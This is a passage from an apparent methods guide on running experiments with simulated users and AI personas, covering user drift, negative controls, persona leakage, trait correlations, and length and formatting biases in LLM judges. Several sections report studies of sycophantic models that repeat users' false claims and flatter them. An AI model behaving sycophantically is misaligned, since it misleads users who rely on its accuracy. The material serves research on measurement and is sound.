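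Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) generalise this point in *The Illusion of Intervention*. They argue that even when the researcher gives both treatments to users with identical descriptions, a simulated experiment is closer to an observational study than to a randomised trial, because users who get different treatments may also differ in other ways. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches, one who discusses exercise in technical terms and one who discusses it in general terms. The model may turn the man into a serious athlete to make the technical conversation coherent.

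In their notation, A is the treatment (which coach he meets), L is what the prompt states about him (his age and sex), X is everything about him, stated or not, and Y is the outcome (how satisfied he is). The average outcome under treatment a is then a sum over all possible values of X:

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L)

The term E[Y | A = a, X, L] is the average satisfaction of one kind of man with that coach. The term P(X | A = a, L) is the probability that the model is simulating that kind of man, given the coach he met and the description in the prompt. In a randomised trial, this term would be P(X | L), because a man's history is settled before he meets a coach. In the simulation, the model fills in his history after reading the coach's messages, so the mix of men can differ between coaches. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

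Suppose that athletes rate any coach 6 out of 10 and other men rate any coach 8, so the coach makes no difference. If the model simulates an athlete 70% of the time with the technical coach and 20% of the time with the other, the averages are:

Technical coach: 0.70 × 6 + 0.30 × 8 = 6.6

General coach: 0.20 × 6 + 0.80 × 8 = 7.6

The general coach seems to be a full point better, only because he mostly met men who are easier to please.

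#### Negative control outcomes

The researcher can't observe all of X, but she can ask the simulated man about parts of it. A negative control outcome is a measurement that the treatment should leave unchanged, so any change reveals a problem. Lin and colleagues give two requirements. The treatment must have no causal effect on the measurement in a real experiment, and the measurement must be sensitive to the unstated attributes that might drift. "Did you play sport at school?" meets both, because a coach can't change what the man did at school, and an athlete is more likely to say yes. "Are you left-handed?" meets only the first, so a stable answer would give little reassurance that the unstated attributes stayed fixed.

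They measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If 80% of the men say yes and 20% say no with the technical coach, and 55% say yes and 45% say no with the other, then:

TV = ½ × (|0.80 − 0.55| + |0.20 − 0.45|) = ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25

A distance of 0 means the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and 1 means they have no answer in common. Here, a quarter of the answers in one condition would have to change to match the distribution in the other.

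Lin and colleagues point out that the distance is biased upwards in small samples, because chance differences can only push it above zero. If the true probabilities are 50/50 in both conditions, 30 answers per condition give an average distance of about 0.10. Five answers per condition, the number Lin and colleagues collected per user for Gemini 3 Flash, give about 0.25. Averaging over many users doesn't remove this bias. A researcher should therefore also calculate the distance between two batches of answers from the *same* condition, and look for drift only above that level.

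#### Adding the missing attributes

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues add the missing attributes to the description:

1. They run each simulated user through both treatments and ask about the outcome, the negative controls and some further attributes in separate copies of the conversation, so that no answer influences another.
2. If the average distance on the negative controls is above a chosen threshold, they pool each user's answers about the further attributes from both treatments.
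3. They pick one of the pooled answers at random and add it to that user's description in both conditions.
4. They start new conversations with the longer descriptions, and repeat until the distance is small enough or they run out of budget.

In the coaching example, 70% of the answers from one condition and 20% from the other describe an athlete, so about 45% of the pooled answers do. If the model follows the new descriptions, 45% of the men will be athletes with either coach. Both coaches will then average 7.1, so the false difference will disappear.

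Lin and colleagues tried this on six models in three settings. In one, users answered a political survey question after reading a leading statement. In the other two, an AI agent argued for or against a book or a film, and users said how likely they were to read or watch it. Drift fell consistently in the survey. In the conversations, it fell for many models but hardly changed for others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B.

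In the survey, the effect on drift depended on which attributes were added. Adding users' region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift in several models. Adding religion reduced it in many models, and adding answers to questions about the experiment's topic reduced it further. Simulated users often have the kind of demographic profile that increased drift, so a long profile is no evidence that a researcher has controlled the relevant attributes.

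The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then stabilised. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that drift had biased the original estimates, but they warn that a stable estimate can still be biased. Some of their negative controls were also weak. In the book experiment, answers to demographic questions barely changed in some models while the estimated effect kept changing. Asking whether the user had already heard of the book is a more relevant control, but the conversation could affect the answer.

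Adding attributes to a prompt can make simulated behaviour less realistic, a drawback that controlling for them in a statistical analysis doesn't have. When Gui and Toubia stated a competitor's price in the prompt, their simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers don't compare prices so closely. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of stated customer characteristics from 14 to 30. The simulation became more accurate at first, then less accurate, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned.

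Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model that the price is random and what range it comes from. This reduced prediction errors in every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers, so the mention of randomness may not account for all of the reduction. The method doesn't suit the Sydney experiment, because predicting how an agreeable assistant would reply is a different task from replying.

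### When the persona is the treatment

Adding attributes to a prompt works only if the model keeps to them. Ren and colleagues tested this with the phone cases and similar unrelated choices, under three conditions:

- **Unspecified:** the prompt says nothing about colour.
- **Directional:** it says that the user strongly prefers muted finishes, or strongly prefers vivid ones.
- **Neutral:** it says that the user has no consistent leaning.

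They ran 477 test scenarios, but these reused only 40 question texts. They therefore added 200 newly written questions, 160 about unrelated choices and 40 about the target attribute. They counted a choice as shifted if the total variation distance between the two personas was above 0.15. These are the ranges across the five open-weight models in each test:

| What the prompt states about the unrelated attribute | Scenarios that shifted | New questions that shifted |
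|---|---|---|
| A definite preference | 0% to 3.6% | At most 1 of 320 comparisons |
| No preference | 37.7% to 76.3% | 51% to 81% |

A model can pass the directional test by picking whichever option the prompt names. The neutral condition removes that shortcut. A user with no colour preference could take the tangerine case 70% of the time rather than half, as long as the rate is the same whether or not he likes risk.

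Stating neutrality weakened the association but rarely changed its direction. In the test scenarios, when a choice shifted in both the unspecified and the neutral condition, it shifted in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases. Changing how patient the user was also shifted most choices between horizontal and vertical layouts, so the effect cannot be explained simply by "vivid" and "risky" both suggesting intensity. Models differed a lot on some attributes. When the choice was between equally saturated red and blue, OLMo 2 32B and Qwen3 32B hardly shifted, while Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3.5 9B shifted on more than four fifths of the questions. Researchers therefore have to run these checks on the model they are using.

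Stating a definite preference can also weaken the effect of the target attribute. When the prompt said the user preferred the muted or quiet option, that effect in Qwen3 32B fell to 82% of its original size. Stating neutrality did not weaken it. In the Sydney experiment, a line saying that the assistant is "neither outgoing nor reserved" might let extraversion drift. Calling both versions "reserved" would probably hold it steadier, but the researcher would have to check agreeableness again, and her result would apply only to reserved assistants.

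#### Why asking the model isn't enough

Swapping the brochure colours changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 percentage points, even though the models correctly identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 2 27B also reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference, yet the colours still changed their choices considerably. Three of the five models showed large distortions, and the other two almost none.

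Ren and colleagues found the same mismatch between reports and choices in a wider set of questions. In 515 of 800 combinations of model and question, the model reported the user's neutrality with at least 90% accuracy but still changed its choice with the persona. Asking "Does this user have a colour preference?" tests whether the model can read the prompt, so a researcher has to look at the model's choices to check that the preference stayed fixed.

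Giving each fund each colour equally often cancels some of the distortion on average. But in four models, the balanced estimate was less than 90% of the estimate without colours, so leaving out irrelevant labels is better.

The researchers then looked for the point at which the risk description affects the colour choice. Models use attention to draw on earlier parts of the text as they process later ones. When the researchers blocked attention to the risk description while the model read the options and made its choice, the unwanted shift fell by 72% to 88%. Blocking it while the model processed the statement of neutrality had no consistent effect. The models therefore seem to register the neutrality but still draw on the whole persona when they compare the options.

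This doesn't offer an easy fix, because the model relies on the same attention to apply the risk preference where it belongs. Blocking a fifth of the relevant attention components reduced the average unwanted shift from 0.33 to 0.10, but also about halved the target effect. Instructions did no better, as explicit limits on the persona's scope and prohibitions on using it elsewhere didn't reliably remove the shifts. With detailed life stories added, 41% to 71% of the scenarios still shifted.

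#### Controls that have room to move

Even a good control can fail to detect a change if it starts at its limit. Ren and colleagues gave eight commercial models a baseline profile and found that adding a risk-seeking description moved 16 style choices towards the bolder option by an average of 43 percentage points. Adding a cautious description barely moved them, but the baseline profile already said that the user "prefers low-risk, safe options". When the researchers deleted the lines about safety from the baseline in six open-weight models, the cautious description lowered the share of vivid colour choices by 10 to 46 points.

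This matters for the Sydney experiment because the ordinary assistant is already agreeable. The researcher should compare each version with a neutral one and choose controls on which the neutral version scores somewhere in the middle. A preference between two equally good fonts is suitable if the neutral version splits 60/40 between them, but not if it always picks the same one.

A researcher can also include a persona with an irrelevant trait, to measure how much any persona description changes the answers. In GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, the risk-seeking persona gave ratings outside the middle three points of a seven-point style scale 99% of the time. Punctual and detail-oriented personas did this 12% of the time, so the shift came from the risk description in particular.

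A researcher comparing choices should calculate the distance separately for each order of the options and then average the distances, as Ren and colleagues did. Averaging the probabilities first would hide changes that cancel out, such as the agreeable version picking a font 25 points more often when it comes first and 25 points less often when it comes second.

### Traits that go together in people

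A reasonable objection to holding everything else fixed is that some off-target changes may only reflect how traits go together in people, as when the extraverted persona also became more agreeable. Such changes would then be a sign that the manipulation worked.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) supports the objection. It used a sparse autoencoder to steer a model towards Big Five traits, then tested its social abilities. Agreeableness made the model better at tasks such as managing anger but slightly worse at those that called for self-assertion. Openness improved creativity and adaptability but made the model worse at structured tasks. The paper cites research that found similar trade-offs in people. But it compared its results with the literature one trait at a time, and personality research is large enough to contain a precedent for many possible patterns.

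In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 14 language models and compared the side effects with the "Big Two" model of human personality. In that model, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability tend to rise together, as do extraversion and openness. This is the more demanding test, because the theory specifies which traits should move together. The traits did move together, but in patterns that departed from the Big Two. A researcher therefore can't assume that a side effect is realistic just because the traits are related in people.

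#### Telling expected correlation from contamination

The size of a side effect helps to distinguish contamination from the normal correlation between traits. If two traits have a correlation of r in people, then someone who is d standard deviations above average on one is expected to be about r × d standard deviations above average on the other. Suppose agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at 0.3, and a prompt raises agreeableness by 2.0 human standard deviations. Conscientiousness would then be expected to rise by 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6. A measured rise of 0.7 is roughly what a realistic agreeable character would show. A rise of 1.7 is 1.1 standard deviations more than expected, and that excess is contamination.

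By this standard, the trait vectors in Llama 3 8B interfered with each other far too much. Steering for agreeableness moved conscientiousness about 85% as far as it moved agreeableness. If people vary equally on both scales, the two traits would have to correlate at about 0.85 in people to match that shift.

It also helps to state the other trait in the prompt. Ren and colleagues don't count a shift in an unspecified attribute as a failure, since the prompt never asked the model to hold it fixed. In people, a correlation between traits is only a tendency, and many kind people are careless. If a model told that the assistant is kind but careless still becomes more conscientious than one told that it is unkind and careless, the link between the traits is more rigid than it is in people.

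The following rule combines these tests. Before collecting any data, the researcher puts each attribute she will measure into one of four groups:

| Relation to agreeableness | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the trait | Forgiving a late delivery | It changes with the trait |
| Correlated with it in people | Conscientiousness | It changes by about r × d, and stays put if both prompts specify it |
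| Unrelated to it | Naming capital cities in a quiz | It stays within a small bound |
| Unclear | Optimism | She reports it but doesn't count it as a pass or a failure |

Ren and colleagues sorted their questions in a similar way. For a risk-seeking persona, they classed questions about investments as related to the target attribute and questions about visual style and communication as unrelated. They treated food and travel as ambiguous and left them out of the main results, because people who seek stimulation may enjoy both. The sorting was their own judgement, so they repeated the comparison with the punctual and detail-oriented personas under several stricter or less favourable groupings, and the gap of 87 percentage points never got smaller.

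This rule doesn't apply when a fixed persona receives different treatments. Income and education are correlated in people, but neither should change because a simulated customer saw a different price.

Even an expected correlation between traits can confound the result. If conscientious assistants check facts more carefully, a realistic rise in conscientiousness alongside agreeableness would increase corrections and hide part of any decrease caused by agreeableness. To isolate the effect of agreeableness, the researcher would have to keep conscientiousness the same in both versions.

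### Criteria fixed in advance

Three criteria, chosen before the researcher sees any results, make the check hard to pass by accident:

1. The target trait moves in the predicted direction.
2. No other attribute moves more than the target does.
3. All other movement stays within a stated bound.

The researcher needs a common scale, such as standard deviations among people, to apply the second criterion. This criterion is weak on its own, since a manipulation that moved conscientiousness 85% as far as agreeableness would satisfy it. The main check is the bound, which limits how far the change in a correlated trait can depart from r × d and how much an unrelated attribute can change.

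The bound should depend on what the researcher wants to rule out. For example, she may want worse geography to account for less than a fifth (3.6 points) of the 18-point gap in the Sydney experiment. If she assumes that each point lost on a capital-city quiz lowers the correction rate by at most one point, she could allow a difference of up to 3 points on the quiz.

The two versions pass only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in their scores lies within the bound. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because it may only mean that the quiz was too short. If the versions score 95.0% and 94.5% on 1,000 questions each, the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 2.5 points, which is within the bound. With 200 questions each, it runs from about −3.9 to 4.9 points, which extends past the bound, so the researcher can't tell whether the true difference is within it.

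Larger experiments need tighter bounds. Ren and colleagues consider a choice between two options on which a trait has no real effect, but where the persona pushes each simulated user towards one option by a small amount, δ. If n users choose, the probability that a standard significance test declares that option the winner is approximately:

Φ(2δ√n − 1.96)

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If δ is 5 percentage points, the experiment gives this false result about 17% of the time with 100 users and about 89% of the time with 1,000. A side effect that a pilot study would probably miss can therefore lead to a confident but false conclusion in the main experiment. To keep the risk at 5%, δ can be at most about 1.6 points with 100 users and 0.16 points with 10,000.

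#### An example from a study of prompts

In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) applied these three criteria to how people phrase requests for advice, rather than to personas. They had extracted six dimensions from 16,447 real prompts and given them names such as density (roughly, how much a prompt asks for per word) and self-disclosure. To test whether the names were accurate, they planned eight kinds of edit and wrote down what each should do before any edited prompts existed. A separate model, given only plain-language descriptions of the dimensions, then wrote 180 pairs of prompts, each pair meant to differ in one respect. Of the 24 criteria, three for each kind of edit, 20 were met.

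Padding a prompt with empty filler was one of the successes. It lowered density by 2.12 standard deviations and self-disclosure by only 0.11. Adding two sentences of personal background gave a less clear result, raising self-disclosure by 0.84 but lowering density by 0.78. When Baek and colleagues scored the same prompts again, the scores varied by about 0.07, which is more than the 0.06 gap between the two effects, and the dimension that moved further changed from one scoring run to the next. The second criterion is of little use unless the target moves further than anything else by more than the measurement noise.

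In one test, the researchers tried to raise density by adding short requirements. Density depends on the ratio of requests to words, and the requirements added both, so this design made the test invalid. The researchers reported this and drew no conclusion from the test.

Baek and colleagues also wrongly predicted that making every requirement vaguer would raise the dimension they had named after soft constraints. It fell by 0.79, even though the edit did make the requests less specific. Making every requirement more precise also lowered it, so it couldn't be a scale from hard to soft. They now suspect that it measures how far a prompt mixes precise and vague requirements. They say they arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results, and would have to test it with new edits that make half the requirements precise and leave the other half vague.

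## Separating the trait from verbosity and tone

Two versions of a model can score the same on a quiz about capital cities and still write to users very differently. The disagreeable version might answer the message about Sydney with "Sydney isn't the capital. Canberra is." The agreeable one might write three paragraphs that open with "What a lovely idea!", list ferry trips in bullet points, and mention that the user "may want to double-check" the capital. The agreeable reply is longer, more polite, less certain, more emotional and more heavily formatted. Any of these differences could affect the outcome.

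Some persona manipulations lengthen replies and others shorten them. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles consistently made replies longer. But in *PersonaFactory* (2026), giving the assistant a description of the user's persona cut its replies to about half their default length.

Steering probably doesn't avoid the problem. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) traced personas as different as "evil", "humorous" and "passionate" to just three attention heads in each of two small models. They call these "style modulation heads" because the heads mostly affect style and have little effect on factual content. If steering such heads is enough to raise a judge's score for a trait, a trait vector is likely to change the tone too.

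### Three routes to the outcome

Length and tone can affect the outcome by changing how well the model does the task, how an LLM judge scores the reply, or what a human reader thinks of it.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared replies to real requests with and without the role the user had given the model, such as "data scientist". They also added rules that a program could check, such as a word limit. In all eight models, the role lowered the share of replies that followed every rule, by 17 to 30 percentage points. One request asked for a search pattern to find salary information in German text and forbade commas. Without a role, the model wrote only the pattern, but as an "analyst" it also introduced and explained the pattern, using four commas.

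Length doesn't explain the reduction in rule-following. The role cut the odds of following a rule to about an eighth (an odds ratio of 0.124), and adjusting for length barely changed the ratio (0.127). Length seems to matter more for unsupported claims. In the Qwen models, roles lowered the score for avoiding such claims by only 0.06 on a five-point scale, and adjusting for length reduced the drop to a non-significant 0.009. Ji and colleagues suggest that a model that elaborates more has more opportunities to make things up.

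Readers can also dislike a manner of writing that does them no harm. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a model's default behaviour with an "objective" persona, which put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two sycophantic ones. Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But when they used the personas for feedback on their emails, the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. Satisfaction ratings alone would have made the objective persona look like a worse writing tutor.

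### How judges respond to length and formatting

A judge that prefers longer replies may be responding to their extra content rather than their length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separates these explanations with two sets of paired answers. In 50 pairs, one answer is a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one answer is complete and the other is the same text cut to roughly 40% of its length. A judge that responds only to quality should prefer the complete answers but not the padded ones.

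The padding score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded answer minus the share in which it chose the original, so 0 means no preference:

| Judge | Padding score | Complete answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | At least 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 96% |

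All five judges recognised completeness, but three of them also rewarded padding. Claude's apparent preference for brevity is a net six pairs out of 50 and could be chance.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem to contradict this. They gave 21 judges ordinary pairs of answers and correlated the difference in length with each judge's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that the length bias reported in 2023 has largely gone. But all five of Soumik's judges are among the 21, so progress between models can't explain the disagreement. The tests, however, differ. Ordinary answers vary in content as well as length, and a bias toward padding may hardly affect the choice when one answer is clearly better. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions. Their result is reassuring for people comparing different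 models' answers, but less so for an experimenter whose two personas say much the same thing at different lengths.

Some automatic scorers favour shorter replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score replies during training, on maths solutions, some of which a model had rewritten to be two or three times longer with the same answer. Four of the reward models were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. One of these four was right 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The fifth reward model was more accurate when the correct solution was verbose (83.7%) than when it was concise (49.5%).

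Formatting may matter more than length. Soumik also gave the judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings and bullet points. Four of the judges preferred markdown by net margins of 40 to 76 percentage points, and GPT-4o preferred it by 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish what most people prefer, but the gap is large. A judge could therefore strongly favour a persona that tends to use bullet points, for reasons unrelated to its trait.

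Researchers should test the judge they plan to use, and preferably also a second judge from another company. When Ji and colleagues had four judges score the same 200 pairs of replies, the estimated effect of a role on expert depth was 0.35 points with Qwen and 0.05 with Claude Opus.

### When style passes for personality

Tone can also raise a manipulation check score directly. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* combined six personality instructions (none, or a high level of one Big Five trait) with three roles and three styles (unspecified, emotional or rational). GPT-5.2 held 20 ten-turn dialogues in each combination, and an LLM judge rated its personality. The table shows how much of the variation in each rating came from the trait instruction and from the style when the model was simply chatting in English:

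| Rated trait | Trait instruction | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 73% | 6% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 64% |
| Extraversion | 33% | 20% |
| Agreeableness | 10% | 45% |
| Neuroticism | 73% | 7% |

Even without a trait instruction, the emotional style made the model seem more agreeable and less conscientious. The model's role also affected its apparent traits. It seemed more conscientious as a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop than in casual chat, where it seemed more open.

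These percentages exaggerate how much style affects agreeableness ratings. The styles included two opposites, emotional and rational, whereas the trait instruction was either absent or high. Since the model is agreeable by default, asking for more agreeableness could hardly raise the score. A "harsh and unkind" instruction would probably have accounted for much more of the variation. Two LLM judges also agreed only moderately on agreeableness (a correlation of 0.50, the lowest of the five traits). Still, a style instruction alone can change the rating a researcher might use to show that an agreeableness prompt worked.

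#### When tone belongs to the trait

A researcher can decide whether a stylistic feature is a confound by asking whether someone could have the trait without it. A kind person can be terse, so reply length isn't part of agreeableness, and the researcher should try to hold it fixed when studying that trait. But talkativeness is part of what people mean by extraversion, so holding length fixed in a study of extraversion would remove some of the trait.

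Certainty is harder to classify in the Sydney experiment. Agreeable people soften their criticism, so "you may want to double-check the capital" is partly an expression of the trait. But the softening also affects the outcome, because a strict grader won't count that reply as a correction. The researcher can separately record whether the reply names Canberra and how firmly. If the agreeable version names Canberra just as often but less firmly, agreeableness has changed how the model delivers corrections but not whether it makes them.

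In experiments on people's reactions, tone is usually part of the treatment, but it becomes a confound again when the claim is specifically about the trait. For example, if a company reports that people trust agreeable chatbots more, the effect may come only from the chatbots' exclamation marks. To find out, the company would need to test a chatbot that uses exclamation marks but isn't agreeable.

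### Sycophancy as a compound construct

Many experiments on sycophancy treat it as a single trait, although it combines several behaviours that a prompt can change at once. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire for rating a chatbot's sycophancy in conversations that have no right answer. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot. The final eight items fell into three factors:

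- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supports the user's view and doesn't question it.
- **Obsequiousness:** it flatters the user and seems eager to please.
- **Excitement:** it seems enthusiastic about the conversation.

The factors were related but distinct, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.62 in the second study. In that study, each of the 291 participants read a conversation with a chatbot whose prompt told it either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The first row of this table gives the difference in average ratings between the two chatbots, on a five-point scale. The other rows show how each factor correlated with other impressions of the chatbot:

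| | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between chatbots | 1.76 | 1.65 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with empathy | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with agreeableness | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with extraversion | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with trust | −0.01 | −0.26 | 0.24 |

One prompt changed all three factors and also made the chatbot more flattering than enthusiastic. The total score correlated with empathy (0.32), agreeableness (0.47) and extraversion (0.27). These correlations were weaker in the third study, but still positive. A chatbot with a high score may therefore also seem kinder and livelier, and people may be responding to those qualities.

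Obsequiousness and excitement correlate with trust in opposite directions, which makes a prompt that changes both particularly hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of obsequiousness lowers trust by 0.2 points, each extra point of excitement raises it by 0.3, and uncritical agreement has no effect. The study's prompt, which raised obsequiousness by 1.65 points and excitement by 0.42, would then lower trust by about 0.2 points (1.65 × 0.2 − 0.42 × 0.3). A prompt that raised obsequiousness by 0.5 points and excitement by 1.5 would raise trust by 0.35. Two laboratories using these prompts could report opposite effects of "sycophancy" without either having made a mistake. The real correlations don't establish such effects, because people who like a chatbot may rate it as both more exciting and more trustworthy.

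LLM judges may not detect that a prompt has changed the factors by different amounts. Rehani and colleagues had three models rate all 838 conversations in the pool from which they drew those for the second and third studies. The difference in excitement was 1.85 to 2.21 points in the models' ratings, about as large as the differences in the other two factors, compared with 0.42 in people's ratings. The sets of conversations weren't identical, but a gap this wide looks like a halo effect. A researcher who relied on these judges would conclude that her prompt had raised excitement about as much as agreement.

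Naveed and Fain's prompts changed agreement, validation, criticism and readiness to back down together, which limits what can be concluded from their results. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the strongly sycophantic persona was accurate only 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default model and 81.9% for the objective persona. Yet participants' ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the default model and the sycophantic personas. Perhaps people don't notice sycophancy beyond the usual amount, since the default model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. They may also have liked the validation but disliked the flattery. The design can't distinguish these explanations, and it can't show whether people disliked the objective persona's disagreement or its lack of reassurance.

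Varying agreement and praise separately would help. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats them as different behaviours inside a model. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim when the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user, whether or not the claim is true. A researcher could cross the two in the Sydney experiment:

| | Accepts that Sydney is the capital | Corrects it |
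|---|---|---|
| **Praises the user** | "Great plan! The capital has so much to see." | "Great plan! The capital is actually Canberra, though." |
| **Doesn't praise** | "The capital has three good museums." | "The capital is Canberra." |

People are responding to praise if they trust both versions in the top row more, and to agreement if they trust both versions in the left-hand column more.

The categories still overlap in practice. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise concerns the quality of the user's work, and calling a bad essay brilliant is both flattery and a false judgement. As Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, phrase counts measure only surface language, and a test for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

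### Crossing the trait with length

The most direct way to separate a trait from reply length is to vary both. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a trait prompt makes replies more helpful, as rated by a judge out of 100. Left alone, the neutral version writes short replies and the trait version writes long ones. She therefore adds two conditions, a neutral version that she tells to write at length and a trait version that she tells to be brief. These scores are invented:

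| | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral persona** | 60 | 68 |
| **Trait persona** | 62 | 71 |

With only the two original conditions, neutral-short and trait-long, she would have reported a gap of 71 − 60 = 11 points and attributed it to the trait. The full table allows her to estimate each effect with the other held fixed:

Trait: [(62 − 60) + (71 − 68)] / 2 = (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5

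Length: [(68 − 60) + (71 − 62)] / 2 = (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5

Length accounts for 8.5 of the 11 points, and the trait for 2.5. The trait adds slightly more to long replies (3 points) than to short ones (2). If those two figures were very different, she should report them separately, because their average would describe neither kind of reply.

She may also need more data than she expected. If scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 15 and she collects 100 replies per condition, the naive gap of 11 points has a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 15. The interval for the trait's 2.5 points runs from about −0.4 to 5.4, which includes zero. With 400 replies per condition, it runs from about 1.0 to 4.0.

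The 8.5 points for "length" may reflect additional advice rather than padding, since a model that writes more usually says more. To find out, the researcher can have the judge score padded versions of the neutral short replies, like those in Soumik's test. A score of 61 would suggest that nearly all of the long replies' advantage came from content, while a score of 67 would suggest that most of it came from padding.

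The design works only if the model follows the length instructions. Ji and colleagues found that length limits were among the rules that assigning a role most often caused models to break. The researcher therefore has to count the words in each condition. She should count only the text that the user sees, because Wu and colleagues warn that reported totals can include the model's hidden reasoning. She should also avoid very tight limits. If the agreeable version is limited to 40 words and uses 25 of them to be kind, it may leave out the correction for lack of space.

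### Other ways to control style

Crossing deals well with length, but a researcher can't easily vary politeness, certainty and formatting in the same experiment. Other controls each block different routes:

| Control | What it can deal with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Style-only persona | An effect of tone on the task, the judge or the reader | The style may bring some of the trait with it |
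| Rewriting replies with the same content | The judge's and the reader's reactions to tone | Effects on the task |
| Blind scoring of extracted answers | The judge's reaction to length and tone | Effects on the task and the reader |
| Regression on length | An effect of length, under strong assumptions | Tone, and anything that affects both length and the outcome |

A **style-only persona** writes like the trait persona but isn't told to have the trait. In the Sydney experiment, its prompt might be "Use a soft, friendly tone, but assess the user's claims as you normally would." Suppose the neutral version corrects 80% of errors, the style-only version 70% and the agreeable version 66%. Style alone then produces 10 of the 14 points separating the neutral and agreeable versions. The opposite condition, a kind assistant who writes plain, businesslike prose, is a useful addition. If this assistant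 also corrects fewer errors than the neutral version, the effect doesn't depend on a soft tone. A soft tone can make the model seem more agreeable, as the emotional style did, so the researcher should give the style-only version the same behavioural test as the others. If the style-only version forgives more late deliveries than the neutral one, it isn't a style-only control.

**Rewriting** suits experiments on judges and readers. The researcher has a model rewrite the neutral version's replies in a friendlier tone without changing any facts. This can't show whether agreeableness changes corrections, because the neutral replies already determine what gets corrected. Rewriting also tends to change other things, such as grammar. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. Suppose friendliness raises a reply's score from 60 to 70, but any rewritten reply also gains 4 points from added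 polish. A friendly reply that scores 70 becomes a cool one that scores 64, so friendliness seems to add only 6 points. Rewriting the cool version to be friendly again gives 74, and comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference, 74 − 64 = 10. The correction works only if rewriting adds the same amount in both directions.

People should check a sample of the rewrites too. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals to check that the edits hadn't made them worse. A model had made 250 of the answers wordier and changed the emotional tone of the other 250, and three students rated each pair. The researcher also needs to check that the new style is noticeable. In *PersonaFactory*, the intended style was recognisable in 75.7% of replies when the model wrote in that style from the start, and in 67.1% when it restyled them afterwards.

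**Blind scoring** requires removing clues from the replies as well as hiding the name of the condition. Ji and colleagues hid the labels from their human annotators and shuffled the replies, but a reply that begins "As an analyst, I will" still reveals its condition. For the Sydney experiment, a separate model could copy out only the words that identify the capital, or write "none". The grader would then see "Canberra", "Sydney" or "none", without the tone of the reply. The researcher should check the extraction by hand for hedged replies, because an extractor that misses gentle corrections would reintroduce the bias. This method takes little work, and she should use it whenever the outcome is a fact that a reply either contains or doesn't.

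### Why adjusting for length can mislead

Regression on length is tempting because it needs no new data. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed a well-known version for a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Slightly simplified, they model the probability that the judge prefers the tested model as:

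logistic(model difference + φ × length difference + task difficulty)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, φ is the estimated influence of length, and the effect of the length difference levels off when one answer is much longer. Setting the length difference to zero estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. Before the adjustment, one GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Afterwards, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also brought the ranking of models closer to people's preferences.

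Adjusting the win rate for length didn't completely remove the influence of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since very short answers leave out useful content.

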